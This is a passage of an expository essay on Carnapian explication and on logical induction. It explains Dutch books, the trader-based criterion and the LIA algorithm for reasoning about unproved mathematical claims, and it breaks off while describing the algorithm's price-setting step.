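# Defining informal concepts precisely when the definition cannot be computed: logical induction and similar cases

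## Informal concepts, precise definitions and three ways of being too hard to compute

Many exact concepts began as vague ones. Physicists replaced "warmer" with temperature, and logicians replaced "follows from" with formal rules of deduction. Usually people can use the new concept at once. For example, anyone with a thermometer can measure temperature. But a small family of definitions in logic, statistics and computer science fully specifies what it would mean to reason well about some kind of question, even though no physical computer could carry out the reasoning.

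Logical induction belongs to that family. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed it as an account of good reasoning about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They also gave an algorithm that meets their definition, and called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Whether an exact definition of good reasoning is useful when nobody can apply it depends on what one wants from a definition. Discussions of that question usually start with the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

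### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap used the term explication for replacing an informal concept with a precise one that is similar enough and more useful for some purpose. He called the informal concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, quote the four requirements he set in 1950. The explicatum must be similar enough to the explicandum that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old concept. It must be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It must be fruitful, meaning that it figures in many general statements (empirical laws for an empirical concept, theorems for a logical one). It should also be as simple as the other three requirements allow. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's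 entry on Carnap, all four are matters of degree, and one explicandum may have several explicata for different purposes, so it is a mistake to ask which one is correct.

Carnap cared much more about fruitfulness than about similarity. Everyday speakers used to count whales as fish. Zoologists replaced that concept with one that excludes whales, and they accepted the poor match because they could state many more general truths about the new class. Dutilh Novaes and Reck go further and hold that some mismatch is what makes explication worthwhile, since nobody would learn anything from a perfect match. But a concept that fits too badly no longer counts as a replacement for the original, so the two criteria are in tension in every explication.

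Carnap's list of requirements for an explication does not include computability. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, takes exactness to require rules that determine when a sentence such as "the probability of h given e is r" is true. Rules can do that without giving anyone a way to find out whether the sentence is true, so an uncomputable function (one that no algorithm computes, however much time and memory it gets) can be exact. It can also be fruitful, because mathematicians can prove theorems about functions whose values they cannot calculate. Similarity is harder to satisfy, because a mathematician who wants a number for her confidence in the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the prime numbers, cannot use a probability that nobody will ever compute. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, prefers a looser reading of similarity,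 on which the explicatum has to serve the explicandum's theoretical purposes. An uncomputable definition can meet that requirement if those purposes are proving and arguing rather than producing estimates.

An intractable definition (from here on, one that people cannot compute in practice) does give up one real benefit, the help people get from running a formula. Dutilh Novaes and Reck find Carnap's idea of fruitfulness too thin and fill it out with statistical prediction rules, simple formulas that researchers fit to past data. In one typical study from a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl, trained counsellors interviewed college freshmen for 45 minutes each and then predicted their grades. A formula with two inputs, high school grades and one aptitude test, beat 11 of the 14 counsellors. Another formula, the Goldberg rule, uses a personality questionnaire to classify psychiatric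 patients as neurotic or psychotic and gets 70% right, against 55 to 67% for experts. These gains come from running the formula, which always gives the same output for the same input, regardless of what the clinician diagnosed earlier. An intractable definition can help only through what people prove with it or notice because of it.

### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that replacing ordinary concepts with exact scientific ones missed the point of philosophy. In 1963 he wrote that doing this for someone puzzled by an ordinary concept would only "change the subject", and he compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

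Carnap answered with an analogy. Ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but a bacteriologist who needs very thin slices is right to use a microtome, an instrument built to cut them. Nobody accuses her of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher defends explication but thinks this defence fails, because the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, whereas someone who asks whether a piece of evidence makes a hypothesis more probable, in the ordinary sense of "probable", is asking about the ordinary concept.

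Maher's own reply is better, and he illustrates it with the French philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that finding something which is both F and G makes the law "All F are G" more probable. Trying to state this claim exactly reveals that Nicod didn't specify what else the reasoner already knows. Maher specified that the reasoner has no background evidence, defined an exact counterpart of "makes more probable", and proved that the resulting version of Nicod's claim is false. That proof alone does not refute Nicod, but Maher had already argued that his exact concept agrees with the ordinary one in other cases, which is some reason to expect agreement in this one. He also translated the proof back into ordinary terms and found that it still made sense, so working with the exact concept gave him an argument about the original claim.

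Pinder thinks the literature has oversimplified Strawson's objection. He considers a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke, though neither seems to be mistaken. One might conclude that the plate is neither warm nor cold and has no such property. If we replace "warm" with "temperature", the puzzle vanishes, since at least one of them is wrong about the temperature, but this doesn't explain why the original argument looked sound. Pinder argues that this charge applies when a theorist drops the old concept for the purpose at hand, which he calls full explication. In partial explication the old and new concepts stay in use side by side, and Maher's way of arguing needs both. Strawson also complained that when exact concepts are built to fit ordinary ones closely, the real explanation comes from the informal remarks that connect the two. Pinder grants much of this but thinks Strawson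 overstated it, because an argument like Maher's cannot do without the proof about the exact concept.

Logical induction is a partial explication. No one proposes that mathematicians stop saying they are fairly confident of a conjecture, so the objection about changing the subject mostly does not apply. The objection about connecting remarks still does, because a theorem about logical induction bears on mathematical confidence only as far as someone has shown that the two correspond.

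Almost exactly this dispute broke out in the comments on a blog post by the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan, which also explains the underlying problem well (Yuan (2016), *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*). The philosopher David Corfield objected that mathematicians get much of their confidence from analogies between theories, and he saw little about that in the logical induction paper. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, replied that logical induction does learn correlations between two families of statements if some efficient method can list both. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies can take that form. Yuan answered that how people actually use analogy is mostly a matter for cognitive science, and that the paper is about how an ideal but computationally limited mathematician ought to reason. He is right about the paper's aim, but his answer doesn't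 resolve Shulman's doubt, which is about similarity.

### Standards, procedures and approximations

Yuan's "ought" marks a distinction between standards, procedures and approximations that discussions of intractable definitions often blur. A standard defines what counts as doing well, a procedure is a way to meet that standard, and an approximation is a way to get close to it.

Prime numbers are a small example. By definition, a whole number above 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it. One way to check this is trial division, which tries every possible divisor up to the square root. For a 400-digit number, that can mean about $10^{200}$ divisions, which no computer will ever finish. Yuan mentions an approximation that needs no divisions. Before any tests, a reasonable probability that a large number $N$ is prime is about $1/\ln N$, or roughly 1 in 920 for a 400-digit number.

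Computer scientists have much faster procedures than trial division. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a test for primality that is always correct and runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time stays below a fixed power of the input size, here the number of digits. Trial division does not run in polynomial time, because every two extra digits multiply the work by ten. Polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for "efficient", but it is a rough one, because it includes running times that grow as the hundredth power of the input size, which are useless in practice.

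The definition of "prime" stayed the same through all of this, and the slowness was a fault of trial division. Similarly, the condition that Garrabrant and colleagues place on a reasoner's probabilities is a standard, and their algorithm is one procedure for meeting it. Someone who objects that the algorithm is hopelessly slow is criticising the procedure, and would need a further argument to criticise the standard.

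### Uncomputable, infeasible, hard in the worst case

"Too hard to compute" covers several different situations. The most severe is that no procedure exists at all, and the best-known example in the theory of reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 as a way to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Suppose the data so far form a string of bits $x$. Fix a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program, and add up a weight for every program that would print the data:

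$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p)\, =\, x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U(p) = x\ldots$ means that the output of program $p$ begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits, counted only up to the point where $x$ is complete so that nothing enters the sum twice. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. $M(x)$ is also the chance that the machine's output starts with $x$ if we feed it coin flips in place of a program. The probability that the next bit after $x$ is a 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

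If some program of $k$ bits generates the data, the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most $k$ times, however long the data become. This is because that program alone contributes $2^{-k}$ to the sum, so the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the bits that actually came can never fall below $2^{-k}$. Each time the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, that product falls by at least half, which can happen at most $k$ times. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a more general version, in which the method does as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error.

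No algorithm computes $M$. An algorithm that did would have to determine which programs ever print $x$, and Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem shows that no general method can answer questions of that kind. We can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight when it finishes printing $x$. The running total approaches $M(x)$, but we never know how much is still missing, however fast the hardware is.

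Logical induction is a step easier. It is infeasible, meaning that an algorithm can compute the probabilities, but running it would take more resources than any physical computer has. "Logical Induction" lists computability first among the properties a reasoner should have, and notes that this requirement rules out a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and coauthors, which Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed has no computable approximation. The paper also acknowledges that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that its guarantees are asymptotic, so they describe the limit of unlimited time without specifying how long the reasoner will take to do well.

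Bayesian networks present a milder difficulty. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, connected by arrows. Each variable has a small table giving its probabilities for every setting of the variables that point to it. Exact inference means computing, for example, the probability of a disease given the symptoms. In principle, this can be done by adding up the probabilities of every combination of values that fits the observed symptoms. But 40 yes-or-no variables have about a trillion combinations, and each additional variable doubles the number.

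Cleverer methods avoid much of this work, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which someone can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

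The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, known as satisfiability, is to decide whether any assignment of $n$ true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list. Every problem in NP reduces to it. In the network, each variable is a fair coin and each condition has its own node. A further chain of nodes ends in "true" if every condition holds and "false" otherwise. The probability of that final "true" is the number of successful assignments divided by $2^n$, so it is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always do exact inference quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

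"Always" matters here. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and it is compatible with fast exact answers on many networks that people actually build. When at most one path joins any two variables, for example, exact inference takes polynomial time. (Approximate inference can be hard in the worst case too.)

### The 87,653rd digit of pi

Solomonoff induction and Bayesian networks both treat the reasoner as already knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience. It is built into the ordinary laws of probability, and logical induction was invented to drop it.

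Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. If the output depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, thinking will not help, and one has to look at the coin. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, the uncertainty is logical, because there is nothing to observe and a person can find the answer by thinking for longer.

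Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation that one has not done. Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If $\varphi$ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Whenever $A$ implies $B$, the laws of probability require $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$, so a reasoner who obeys them must be at least as sure of $\varphi$ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If $\varphi$ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that $\Pr(\varphi)$ must be 0. The sensible probability for someone who has not done the calculation is about one in ten, which the laws rule out in both cases.

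Yuan derives the same conclusion from a short definition. Call probabilities over sentences coherent if they meet these conditions:

- a trivially true sentence gets probability 1;
- logically equivalent sentences get equal probabilities;
- $\Pr(A) = \Pr(A \text{ and } B) + \Pr(A \text{ and not } B)$.

Given the axioms of arithmetic, every provable sentence is equivalent to a trivially true one, so a coherent reasoner gives it probability 1, however long its shortest proof. The reasoner can be unsure only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, which rules out uncertainty about any digit of pi, since the axioms determine each one.

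### Dutch books

It is hard to dismiss the laws of probability as too strict for reasoners who have to think, because a famous argument supports those laws. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to a reasoner, that together guarantee the reasoner a loss. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, describes arguments from such bets as the best-known justification for the view that degrees of belief should obey the probability calculus.

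Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain, and treats those numbers as fair prices in dollars for two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She will buy both for $1.20, and since exactly one pays, she will lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. Between the two world wars, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a reasoner can avoid all guaranteed losses of this kind only if her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

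The same test applies to pi. A reasoner who gives $\varphi$ probability 0.1 will sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If the digit is a 7, she loses 90 cents in every possible circumstance, because pi could not have had a different digit there. Formally, this is a Dutch book like the one about rain. To avoid every such Dutch book, she must price tickets on theorems at $1 and tickets on refutable sentences at $0, which again requires logical omniscience.

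The two losses still seem very different. Anyone can see that the rain tickets cost too much by adding two numbers. To exploit the pi ticket on purpose, the bookmaker has to know the digit, and the reasoner's only fault is that she has not calculated it. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute it to comply with the theory, even when the computing costs more than the prize. Hacking took up Savage's puzzle in 1967 and observed that it arises for logical consequence in general, not just for pi. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Both Good and Hacking proposed weaker forms of coherence for reasoners with limited powers.

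A natural way to weaken it is to enforce $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$ only once the reasoner has proved that $A$ implies $B$. This removes the absurdity about 1 + 1 = 2 but, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found. A reasoner who assigned a 99% probability to the digit being a 7, for no reason, would break no rule until she did the calculation. They propose keeping the bookmaker but limiting him to betting strategies that a computer can run in polynomial time.

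## How logical induction defines good reasoning about unproved claims

There is no agreed test for good reasoning about unproved claims, so researchers have tended to list desiderata, properties that good reasoning intuitively should have, and to look for patterns and conflicts among them. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 desiderata from the literature before defining anything. The last column of the table gives their judgment of whether their algorithm meets each one.

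| No. | Desideratum | What it asks | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | An algorithm produces the probabilities and refines them over time | Yes |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | With unlimited time, the probabilities obey the laws of probability | Yes |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | They come close to obeying those laws before the proofs arrive | Yes |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Without better information, a claim's probability matches how often similar claims are true | Yes |
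| 5 | Calibration | Claims with probability p are true about a fraction p of the time | Yes |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No extreme confidence without a proof or disproof | Yes |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list keeps a probability above 0, even if the axioms are infinitely many | Yes |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | Given enough time, the reasoner predicts about as well as Solomonoff induction or better | Yes |
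| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities exist and roughly follow Bayes' theorem | Yes |
| 10 | Introspection | Someone who knows something also knows that she knows it | Yes |
| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects her later probabilities to be more accurate than her present ones | Yes |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | Yes |
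| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Confidence in "every x is so" approaches certainty as the confirmed cases approach all cases | No |
| 14 | Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough to use | No |
| 15 | Decision rationality | The reasoner spends its computing on the claims that matter for a decision | No |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers to "what if this theorem were false?" | Unclear |
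| 17 | Use of old evidence | Known facts count in favour of a new theory that explains them | Unclear |

An infeasible algorithm can satisfy the computability requirement, but efficiency requires one that people can use. Decision rationality, which goes back to Savage, further requires the reasoner to think about a question only until the right choice is clear. The paper's algorithm does not do this, and there is no obvious way to focus it on one particular conjecture.

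Coherence in the limit permits bad reasoning along the way. Suppose a program takes years to run on the input 7. A reasoner could be certain both that it will output 0 and that it will output 1, correct herself only when the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit. Approximate coherence rules this out because it requires her to recognize early that the two claims exclude each other and to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 1.

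Calibration is also a weak requirement by itself. If a list contains each claim along with its negation, exactly half of the list is true, so giving every item a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated. But these probabilities contain no information. The fourth desideratum requires more useful probabilities, such as one in ten for a particular value of an uncomputed digit of pi.

Non-dogmatism matters because a reasoner who updates by Bayes' theorem can never move away from a probability of 0 or 1. A reasoner who revises her opinions by thinking for longer can, so non-dogmatism requires only that she not stay there without a proof. Kurt Gödel's work showed that strong forms of self-trust are impossible in a formal proof system, but human mathematicians do trust their future reasoning and are mostly right to do so.

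The list deserves some suspicion. Garrabrant and colleagues are not sure that introspection is desirable, since it is unclear where "knowing that you know that you know" should stop. Some of the 17 conflict, so no algorithm can meet them all. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), lists only the first twelve, which are exactly the ones their algorithm meets.

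The definition came out of an attempt by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley to satisfy two of these intuitions at once. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the result, they wanted a reasoner that recognises both patterns in what is provable (a program cannot output both 3 and 4) and statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of pi's digits. Simple algorithms could do either job, but to the researchers' surprise the two kinds of algorithm seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to achieve both. The finished definition mentions neither kind of pattern but makes the twelfth desideratum precise, and the researchers prove that a computable reasoner who satisfies it also satisfies numbers 2 to 11.

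### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

The definition treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. For every sentence $\varphi$ there is a share worth $1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$ the share has a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1, and the reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner is 75% sure of $\varphi$. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day.

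Recording a reasoner's beliefs each day separates what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but if the row of ones is long enough they have to stop and count. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore imagine someone filling in a huge spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. She has to enter probabilities each day, but she can revise them in later columns.

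A deductive process represents the arrival of proofs over time. It is a computable sequence of growing finite sets of sentences, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$, where $D_n$ contains everything proved by day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Another example would be a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner's task is to anticipate what will enter the database, because only copying it would be safe but useless.

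To say how well a trader is doing, we need to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet. In the paper, a world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". This test is deliberately weak. Early on, a plausible world can say that the 87,653rd digit of pi is 7 and also that it is 3, because ruling this out takes arithmetic that may not be in $D_n$ yet. But no plausible world makes both a sentence and its negation true. A computer can check the test for any finite set of sentences, whereas a limited reasoner has no general way to tell whether a world is consistent with all of arithmetic.

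### Traders and what they can win

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate trading with an order for three kinds of share. A trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The order costs

$$4(0.90) - 3(0.05) - 1(0.98) = 2.47$$

dollars. Once the deductive process has announced that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. It owes $1 on Goldbach's conjecture in the plausible worlds where the conjecture is true. So it is ahead by $1.53 or by $0.53, and it needs no opinion about Goldbach's conjecture to know that it has made money. Before the announcement there are still plausible worlds in which 1 + 1 is not 2, and in the worst of them the trader is $6.47 down.

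In that example the order sizes were fixed numbers. In general they are formulas that depend on the prices. A trading strategy for day $n$ has the form

$$T_n = \xi_1(\varphi_1 - p_1) + \dots + \xi_k(\varphi_k - p_k),$$

where $p_i$ is the price of $\varphi_i$ that day and $\varphi_i - p_i$ stands for buying one share at that price. Each $\xi_i$ is a formula whose inputs are the prices up to and including day $n$, and a negative value means selling. A trader is a sequence of these strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program can write out the strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. Such traders get more time to think every day, but their time can grow only so fast.

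To decide whether a trader has beaten the market, add up its cash and shares after each day and value the total in every world that is plausible on that day. This gives a large set of possible net worths:

$$\{\, \mathbb{W}(T_1 + \dots + T_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\}$$

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below and unbounded above.

Suppose that "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, that a trader buys one share a day, and that the deductive process outputs the sentence on day 10. On day 9 the trader holds nine shares, and in the worst plausible world it has lost $4.50. From day 10 on, each share has earned 50 cents in every plausible world, so the trader has gained $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed $4.50 while its gains have no limit.

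The lower bound excludes gambling systems that work only with unlimited credit. Someone who doubles her stake after every loss will almost surely come out ahead eventually, but the amount she might lose first has no limit. Earlier work on testing probability forecasts by betting against them uses a similar rule. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), the bettor must choose bets that can never take its capital below zero, whatever the other players do.

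A trader can also profit from sentences that can't be proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but neither sentence alone, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents. Once the deductive process outputs "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", at least one of the sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

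A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to the deductive process. Such a market is called a logical inductor, and the paper's main theorem is that a computable one exists for every deductive process. The market can price sentences about almost anything that a formal language can express. For example, *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, considers programs that play a game after reading each other's code. There $\varphi$ can be the sentence "my opponent cooperates", and its price represents a program's confidence in that sentence while the search for a proof continues.

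### An arbitrage worked through

Suppose that a sentence $A$ costs 40 cents today and "not not $A$" costs 55 cents. The two are true in exactly the same plausible worlds, so they ought to cost the same. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a strategy that buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price gap in dollars, here 0.15. It buys 0.15 shares of $A$ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of "not not $A$" for 8.25 cents, for a profit of 2.25 cents. The shares it owns and the shares it owes cancel whether or not $A$ is true.

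The profit from a gap of $\delta$ is $\delta^2$. If the gap stays at 0.15, the trader earns $0.0225 a day forever at no risk, so it exploits the market. It also exploits the market if the gap varies but keeps returning to some fixed size.

Suppose instead that the gap slowly closes and is $0.15/n$ on day $n$. The trader's daily profits are then $0.0225/n^2$, which add up to less than 4 cents over all time, so this trader does not exploit the market. But another trader can multiply every order by $n$. It earns $0.0225/n$ on day $n$, still at no risk, and its total profit grows without limit, though very slowly. So the criterion requires the gap to close faster than $0.15/n$.

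However, the criterion allows any finite stretch of bad pricing. A market could leave the gap at 0.15 for a million days, then close it permanently, and still be a logical inductor, even though the first trader would have collected $22,500.

### "My price today is below 50 cents"

The formulas in a trading strategy have to be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in prices changes an order only slightly. Garrabrant and colleagues impose this condition because a formal language that can describe computations can also describe the market itself. For each day, a method that goes back to Gödel produces a sentence $\chi$ that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents.

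A trader could buy one share of $\chi$ if its price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. If the price is 49 cents, $\chi$ is true, and the trader has paid 49 cents for a share worth $1. If the price is 50 cents, $\chi$ is false, and the trader has collected 50 cents for a worthless share. The reasoner loses at least 50 cents at any price. Since each day has its own version of $\chi$, the trader can wait for the deductive process to settle one before trading on another. It then never risks more than 50 cents on an open trade, and its total winnings grow without limit. No computable market could satisfy the definition if it allowed this trader.

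The trader's behaviour jumps at exactly 50 cents, which continuity forbids. A permitted version might buy one share at any price up to 49 cents, sell one at any price from 51 cents up, and order $(0.50 - p)/0.01$ shares at a price $p$ in between. At 50 cents it orders nothing, so it cannot profit. Every continuous strategy for a single sentence has a price at which it cannot profit. If it would buy at one price and sell at another, it does neither at some price between them. If it would buy at every price, the reasoner can set the price to $1, and if it would sell at every price, she can set the price to 0. Neither price leaves room for profit.

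One way to understand the condition is that traders see prices only to a finite precision. Garrabrant and colleagues also give a human version of the puzzle. A friend with an extremely precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you are confident that you will, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you doubt it, you have a reason to be confident. The only stable probability is so close to 80% that you cannot tell on which side of it the scanner will find you. A logical inductor ends up in the same position. MIRI reports that its probabilities on the 50-cent sentences go extremely close to 50%, and that no polynomial-time method can tell whether the next one will be slightly above or below.

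The idea has a precedent in the theory of forecasting. *Defensive forecasting* describes a game in which, each round, a sceptic announces a continuous betting strategy, a forecaster then announces a probability, and both then learn the outcome. The main theorem is that the forecaster can prevent the sceptic's capital from growing, whatever the outcomes are. Every bet in that game is settled at the end of its round, whereas logical induction has to handle sentences that may not be proved for centuries, if ever, and the logical connections between them.

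### Which parts of the definition are arbitrary

Limiting traders to polynomial time is a convention, chosen because polynomial-time functions are convenient to combine in proofs. The short version of the paper describes the choice as "not crucial to the definition", and the long version considers replacing it with linear or quadratic time. A market that only has to withstand faster, simpler traders would take less work to compute but would miss more patterns.

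The class of trading formulas is also partly arbitrary. The paper builds them from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and a form of division that never divides by anything less than 1. Garrabrant and colleagues say the important properties are that the formulas are continuous, that a program can write them down in polynomial time, and that they can detect many kinds of mispricing. The reasoner could also be applied outside logic. If the bits of a webcam image replaced the mathematical sentences, it would learn to predict the video.

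The definition must limit the traders, however, as the 50-cent sentence $\chi$ shows. A trader with enough time to compute the market's prices in advance doesn't need a discontinuous formula. It can work out that today's price for $\chi$ will be 49 cents and then place a fixed order for one share, which is trivially continuous. This trader beats any market whose prices it can compute. The reasoner must therefore always be able to compute more than the traders the definition protects her against. No computable market can withstand all computable traders, and no market with prices computable in polynomial time can withstand all polynomial-time traders.

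Changing the limit on the traders' running time changes the definition and the theorems that follow from it. A market that withstands only linear-time traders would lack some of the proven properties of logical inductors. The criterion is therefore more accurately described as a family of definitions, one for each class of traders. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) makes a similar choice of class explicit in its standard for agents that face a long series of decisions. The agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis, "or more generally each hypothesis in some class", and follow the ones that lead to the rewards they predict.

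### How the criterion differs from avoiding Dutch books

Avoiding every Dutch book takes logical omniscience, and the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that this is an implausibly strong demand. The logical induction criterion requires a reasoner to avoid only those bets against it that an efficient program can find and whose winnings would grow without limit.

The reasoner who sold the pi ticket for 10 cents fails the classical condition if the digit is a 7, but one bad sale doesn't make her fail the new criterion. Suppose instead that every day, for no reason, she assigns 99% probability to the claim that the next digit on some long list is a 7. A trader can sell her one share at a time for 99 cents, waiting to learn each digit before selling the next share. It loses a cent when the digit is a 7 and gains 99 cents when it is not. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, as they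 appear to be, the trader makes about 89 cents a share on average, and she fails the criterion.

The formal definition only loosely matches the informal requirement that nobody should be able to run a Dutch book "in practice". Someone who lost money on the same two sentences every day for a million days would certainly say that people had exploited her in practice, but under the definition this is not exploitation as long as the losses eventually stop.

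The criterion is stricter than the classical condition in another respect. A Dutch book must guarantee the reasoner a loss, but a trader can exploit a market even if its unlimited gains are only possible. Suppose a reasoner prices some sentence at exactly 0 every day, and the axioms never refute it. A trader can take a free share each day with no risk of loss, and after $n$ days its shares are worth $n$ dollars in some plausible world. The classical condition allows that price, since the reasoner may never have to pay, but the logical induction criterion forbids it.

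## The algorithm that meets the definition, its cost, and what its guarantees say about finite time

A precise definition can still be impossible to meet. For example, no computable market could meet a criterion that required protection against every computable trader. So Garrabrant and colleagues had to show that some computable market meets their criterion, which they did by writing down an algorithm, LIA. It has three parts. TradingFirm combines more and more traders into one, Budgeter limits how much each of those traders can lose, and MarketMaker sets prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing.

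### Merging the traders into one firm

The market has to withstand infinitely many traders, and no program can tell in general which programs run in polynomial time. The standard solution is to list every pair of a program and a polynomial, and to run each program with its paired polynomial as the time limit. If the program doesn't produce a valid strategy for day $n$ within the limit, it places no order that day. Every trader on this list runs in polynomial time, and every polynomial-time trader is on the list, because some pair combines its program with a large enough polynomial.

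TradingFirm admits trader number $k$ on day $k$, so it handles only $n$ traders on day $n$. It can't simply add up their orders. If one trader earned a dollar every day and another lost a dollar every day, the firm would break even, and its total would not show that the first trader was exploiting the market.

Budgeter solves this by capping losses. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and is already $3 down in the worst plausible world. If today's order would lose another $4 in that world, Budgeter halves the order so it loses only the remaining $2. Budgeter then shuts the trader down from the next day on, because the original order would have exceeded the budget. Winnings count towards the budget, so a trader that has done well can place larger orders.

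Nobody can know in advance how large a budget a trader needs. The trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" every day at 50 cents was $4.50 down before the proof arrived. A budget of $4 would have shut it down too early, and a budget of $5 would not. TradingFirm therefore runs a copy of every trader with every whole-number budget, and multiplies the orders of trader $k$ with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$. (On any given day, all budgets above a certain size have the same effect, so the sum is finite in practice.) Since each copy can lose at most $b$ dollars, the whole firm can lose at most

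$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

dollars. If the possible winnings of one copy grow without limit, the firm's do too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited sum is still unlimited and the other copies can subtract no more than $2. So if any polynomial-time trader exploits a market, the firm exploits it as well.

### Prices at which the firm gains almost nothing

MarketMaker now has a single trader to defend against, and it receives that trader's formulas each day before it sets any prices. With one sentence, there is always a price at which the trader can't profit, as in the 50-cent example. Several sentences are harder to price because the trader's order for one can depend on the price of another. Raising one price to stop the trader from buying might cause it to sell three other sentences.

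To show that suitable prices still exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting them. If the current prices are $p$ and the firm would order $T_i(p)$ shares of sentence $i$, the rule replaces $p_i$ with

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ p_i + T_i(p))\bigr).$$

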